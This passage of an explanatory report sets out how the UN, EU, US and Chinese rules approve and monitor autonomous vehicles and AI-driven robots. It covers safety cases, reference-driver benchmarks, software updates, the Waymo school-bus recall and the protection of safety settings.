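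A company shows that it conforms through a self-audit and an independent assessment, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the assessor may be one of the company's own employees. An employee may know the system well enough to find faults that an outsider would miss, but may also want the launch to go ahead. Outside assessors can fail too, as the Nimrod's adviser did despite coming from a separate company. Independence and required objections seem to help only if the assessor carries out the assessment properly and someone has the power to refuse approval.

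### The UN regulation on automated driving

For driverless cars, that someone will often be a government authority. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two matching sets of rules for systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why there are two:

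- UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty. Its members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Each government decides whether to write the rules into its own law.

In early December 2026, Regulation 185 was not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead gave a wait of roughly one month. That fits the global regulation, which Sandhu and colleagues expected to take effect about a month after notification.

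A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding when software is ready for release, and dealing with problems afterwards. The procedures cover the product from development through its use on the road and extend to suppliers. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the product poses no unreasonable risk.

The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, because each has gaps that the others can fill. A simulator can run thousands of near-collisions that would be too dangerous to stage. Track tests show whether real tyres and brakes behave as simulated, and road tests expose the vehicle to situations that nobody thought to simulate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says that authorities would judge whether the simulator is credible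 and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. These checks matter because a robot model can succeed in one simulator and fail in another, as Kim's experiments showed.

The performance requirements are general. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-rule tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets the same rules cover a shuttle bus and a motorway lorry. It also makes refusal harder, since an authority that doubts a safety case cannot cite a failed test. In September, the United Kingdom listed requirements in the text that have no provision for assessing them.

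### How careful is a careful driver?

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This benchmark is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons, but the manufacturer has to work out what it means in practice.

The reaction time a manufacturer assumes for its reference driver, the careful human it compares a driverless car against, can decide whether the car has to avoid a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.75 s stops after 24.2 m, but one who reacts in 1 s hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h. If the reference driver needs a full second, the safety case can treat this collision as one that even a careful human would have had.

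Draft guidance accepts methods based on a reference driver and methods based on good driving behaviour, without presuming that any is better, and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one way to define the concept, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Governments may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), so the first applicants could be working from a draft.

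Cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions pose a harder problem, which Japan raised in October 2026. Such systems depend less on detailed maps and adapt flexibly, but investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group responsible for amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, rightly calls the rules a beginning, not the final validation of the technology.

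### Watching the cars after approval

Approval relies on predictions about mostly future driving, so the manufacturer must keep checking them. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues' list of reportable events includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operational design domain.

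Waiting for collisions is a slow way to find faults, so the European Commission has studied earlier warning signs. It tested several measures on American recordings of ordinary driving, which contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Measured by area under the curve, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

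Crashes are so rare that even a measure this good would flag many uneventful trips. The measure would be more useful for comparing a whole fleet before and after a software update. If the cars began following other vehicles more closely, the manufacturer could investigate before anyone was hurt.

### Europe's machinery rules and "self-evolving" software

Robots in warehouses and factories come under a different law, the European Union's machinery regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but the regulation requires an independent notified body to assess a short list of categories. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For a complete machine, the requirement covers only the learned safety system.

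The European Union puts a category on this list if it carries a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. Two of these further conditions fit learned software well: a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing risk. Harmonised standards are official European standards that a manufacturer can follow to show compliance.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Some machines keep learning after delivery, but developers freeze the model's parameters in most machines before shipping them. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) describes the dispute over whether the term covers both kinds of machine.

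The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen network keeps the same parameters throughout its use, so it is odd to describe it as evolving, let alone by itself. Lawmakers can also draw the line explicitly when they want to, as in the UN framework for cars, which assumes that the software does not learn inside the vehicle.

Intertek argues for the broad reading. It says regulators worry about unpredictable behaviour, which comes from training whether or not the training continues. A frozen network still responds to patterns that nobody programmed. Intertek sells product testing and certification, so it would gain from a rule that sent more products to outside assessors.

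The broad reading fits the danger better, even though it stretches the wording. The network that failed to detect staff in yellow vests made that mistake without learning anything new. The narrow reading also carries a commercial risk for manufacturers, because if the authorities later disagree with it, a manufacturer that relied on it will have sold machines without the required assessment. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, it is safer to use a notified body.

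Manufacturers can also design their machines so that the question hardly matters. If a conventional scanner triggers the protective stop and the network only chooses routes, the network does not perform the safety function. The law thus gives companies a reason to keep the safety function separate from the AI model, as safety engineers already recommend.

### What governs AI in machinery until 2028

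A robot with a learned person detector would originally have come under both the European Union's machinery regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes most of the overlap. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation.

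It will do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reproduces the wording. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

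| Period | Rules for AI that performs a safety function in a machine |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 machinery directive |
| From 20 January 2027 | The machinery regulation's own safety requirements, with independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| By 2 August 2028 | The same, plus the AI requirements in the delegated acts |

For up to a year and a half, the general requirements apply in full but the detailed ones for AI are missing. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the machinery regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that a system meeting those standards also meets the corresponding machinery requirements. EUROGIP adds that the reform moves the obligations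 but does not abolish them, though how well they work will depend on what the Commission writes.

The 2026 regulation also clarifies that the provider's intended purpose determines whether an AI system performs a safety function under the AI Act. A system intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property qualifies, while one intended only for automation, convenience or better performance does not. The rule keeps trivial software out of the high-risk category, but it also gives companies an incentive to describe a network that steers around people as a way of saving time. An assessor can test that description by asking whether the remaining safeguards would still protect people if the network were switched off. The machinery regulation's definition supports this test because it depends on whether a failure could increase the risk.

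### The United States and China

An American carmaker certifies its own vehicles and sells them without prior approval. It must meet federal safety standards that are specific and objective, as the law requires, but none of them covers automated driving itself. NHTSA, the road safety agency, regulates mainly after sale, by investigating defects and making companies recall vehicles.

NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the UN's global regulation before the vote. If the United States decides not to adopt the regulation, it has to explain why in writing. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and behaviour after a crash. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in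 Congress in February, would give the agency clearer powers and replace differing state rules.

A regulatory system that acts after the fact depends on reports of problems. NHTSA has asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years in a lighter form, which it describes as more focused on critical safety information. Fewer reports of tiny scrapes would do little harm, but losing reports of minor crashes would be worse, because these often give the first statistical sign that an update has gone wrong.

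China's mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, sets detailed requirements for cars. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). For example, when a human fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim for a safe stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An authority can check such a rule on a track much more easily than a general duty to be safe, but a fixed list of rules can miss unforeseen hazards.

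China is still planning its standards for humanoid robots. A draft programme from the industry ministry calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading the robots' abilities and a system of unique identifiers, Xinhua reports. The identifiers would let a manufacturer find every robot that contains a faulty part. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 September 2026. Separate mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety are still only proposals, and the international standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is also unfinished.

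### Aircraft and drones

Aviation authorities are still working out how to approve trained networks. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation agency, published proposed specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI for comment. In its earlier guidance, EASA addressed models that assist people or work with them, and assumed that developers freeze the model before approval. Regulation 2026/1744 amends the European law on aviation safety.

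In a 2024 roadmap, the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Lawmakers would resolve the argument over Europe's machinery rules if they adopted the same distinction. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for small drones flying beyond the operator's sight, under which manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted standards instead of obtaining a traditional type certificate. This resembles self-certification and would make containment and flight limits especially important, since no authority would have examined each design as deeply as an airliner's.

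### When a software update needs a new approval

A robot's owner or manufacturer may replace its software many times during its life. Under the machinery regulation, a change after sale, whether physical or digital, is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
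- As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine or the affected part, and must reassess its conformity. The table applies the definition of substantial modification to a robot whose scanner can protect people up to 4 m away.

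| Change | Planned by the manufacturer? | Greater risk? | New safeguard needed? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fixes a route-planning error | Yes | No | No | No |
| The manufacturer retrains the person detector, and it misses more yellow vests | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| The owner raises the top speed from 2.0 to 3.0 m/s | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner installs another company's AI model behind the same scanner and speed limits | No | Possibly | No, if the old ones still suffice | No |

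The faster robot needs 5.1 m to avoid a person walking towards it, so the owner has to fit a longer-range scanner and change the safety controls. The retrained detector may be the most dangerous change in the table, but it falls outside the definition because the manufacturer planned it.

Other duties partly close this gap. The manufacturer's original assessment must cover planned updates. If a notified body examined the detector, the manufacturer must also tell that body about any change that could affect conformity and obtain its approval. But someone has to recognise that the change could affect conformity, and a retrained network may get worse at something nobody thought to retest. Rerunning a fixed set of old scenarios before every release would at least catch mistakes developers already know about.

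Replacing the AI model behind an unchanged scanner is much easier to justify, provided the safeguards cover everything the new model could do. The owner can then change the model without repeating much work, as with ASTM's run-time assurance.

Carmakers face a similar question every few weeks, when they update their software. A separate UN regulation requires them to manage these updates and check whether each one affects an approved feature. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, testing, changes and monitoring, so that model updates would not need re-approval. This would speed up fixes, and authorities could not realistically repeat a full approval every month. But manufacturers would judge their own updates, so the authority would need to see test results and fleet data soon enough to stop a bad update.

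### Waymo and the school buses

A Waymo recall shows how difficult it can be to tell whether an update has worked. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed one of its driverless cars going round a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. American drivers must wait in this situation because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

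By 20 November, bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the school year began about 13 weeks earlier. Waymo identified a software problem and finished updating its cars by 17 November. In December, although nobody had been injured, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing mostly documented a change that the cars had already received over the air, so none of them had to return to a garage.

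The update may have reduced illegal passes, but it did not end them. The district continued to report them into January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, opened its own inquiry that month.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long a proper check of the update would have taken. Before the update, buses in Austin recorded about 1.5 passes a week. If nothing had changed, there would have been only a 5% chance of going just over two school weeks without a pass. Waymo or NHTSA could therefore have had reasonable evidence of an improvement by early December, at least in Austin, but showing that the cars almost never passed a bus would have taken far longer.

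A bystander and a school district, both outsiders with cameras, supplied much of the evidence. The UN rules might not have done better, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone, braking hard or leaving its operational design domain might not trigger any of the reports that Sandhu and colleagues list. A regulator could also ask manufacturers to report repeated traffic offences, and could require a test of the specific fault before accepting that an update has fixed it.

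### Protecting the safety settings

All of these approvals depend on the machine keeping its approved software and limits. An intruder could change them, but so could a supervisor who is tired of a robot stopping and raises its speed limit for the night shift.

The machinery regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must record interventions in that software. The log of safety software versions must stay available for five years after each upload, so that investigators can find out which version a robot was running at the time of an accident.

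Manufacturers commonly meet such requirements by digitally signing each update with a secret key. The robot accepts only files whose signature matches. The safety controller can also calculate a checksum of its settings, a short number that changes if anyone alters a speed limit or the edge of a protective zone. An inspector compares it with the number recorded at installation. Keeping the safety controller separate from the AI model's computer also helps, because someone who takes over the model then cannot rewrite the robot's safety limits.

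A valid signature shows where an update came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the update is safe. Someone who steals the signing key could sign anything. An old version with a known fault also carries a valid signature, so the robot should refuse to reinstall it without special authorisation.

The UN rules for cars also require the manufacturer to be able to disable the driving system remotely and keep it disabled until someone restores authorisation. This could have kept a faulty version off the road around schools. But an attacker who gained control of the switch could disable thousands of cars at once, some of them in tunnels or on railway crossings. When disabled, each car should therefore carry out its normal fallback rather than stop dead. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet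 (GlobalAutoRegs).
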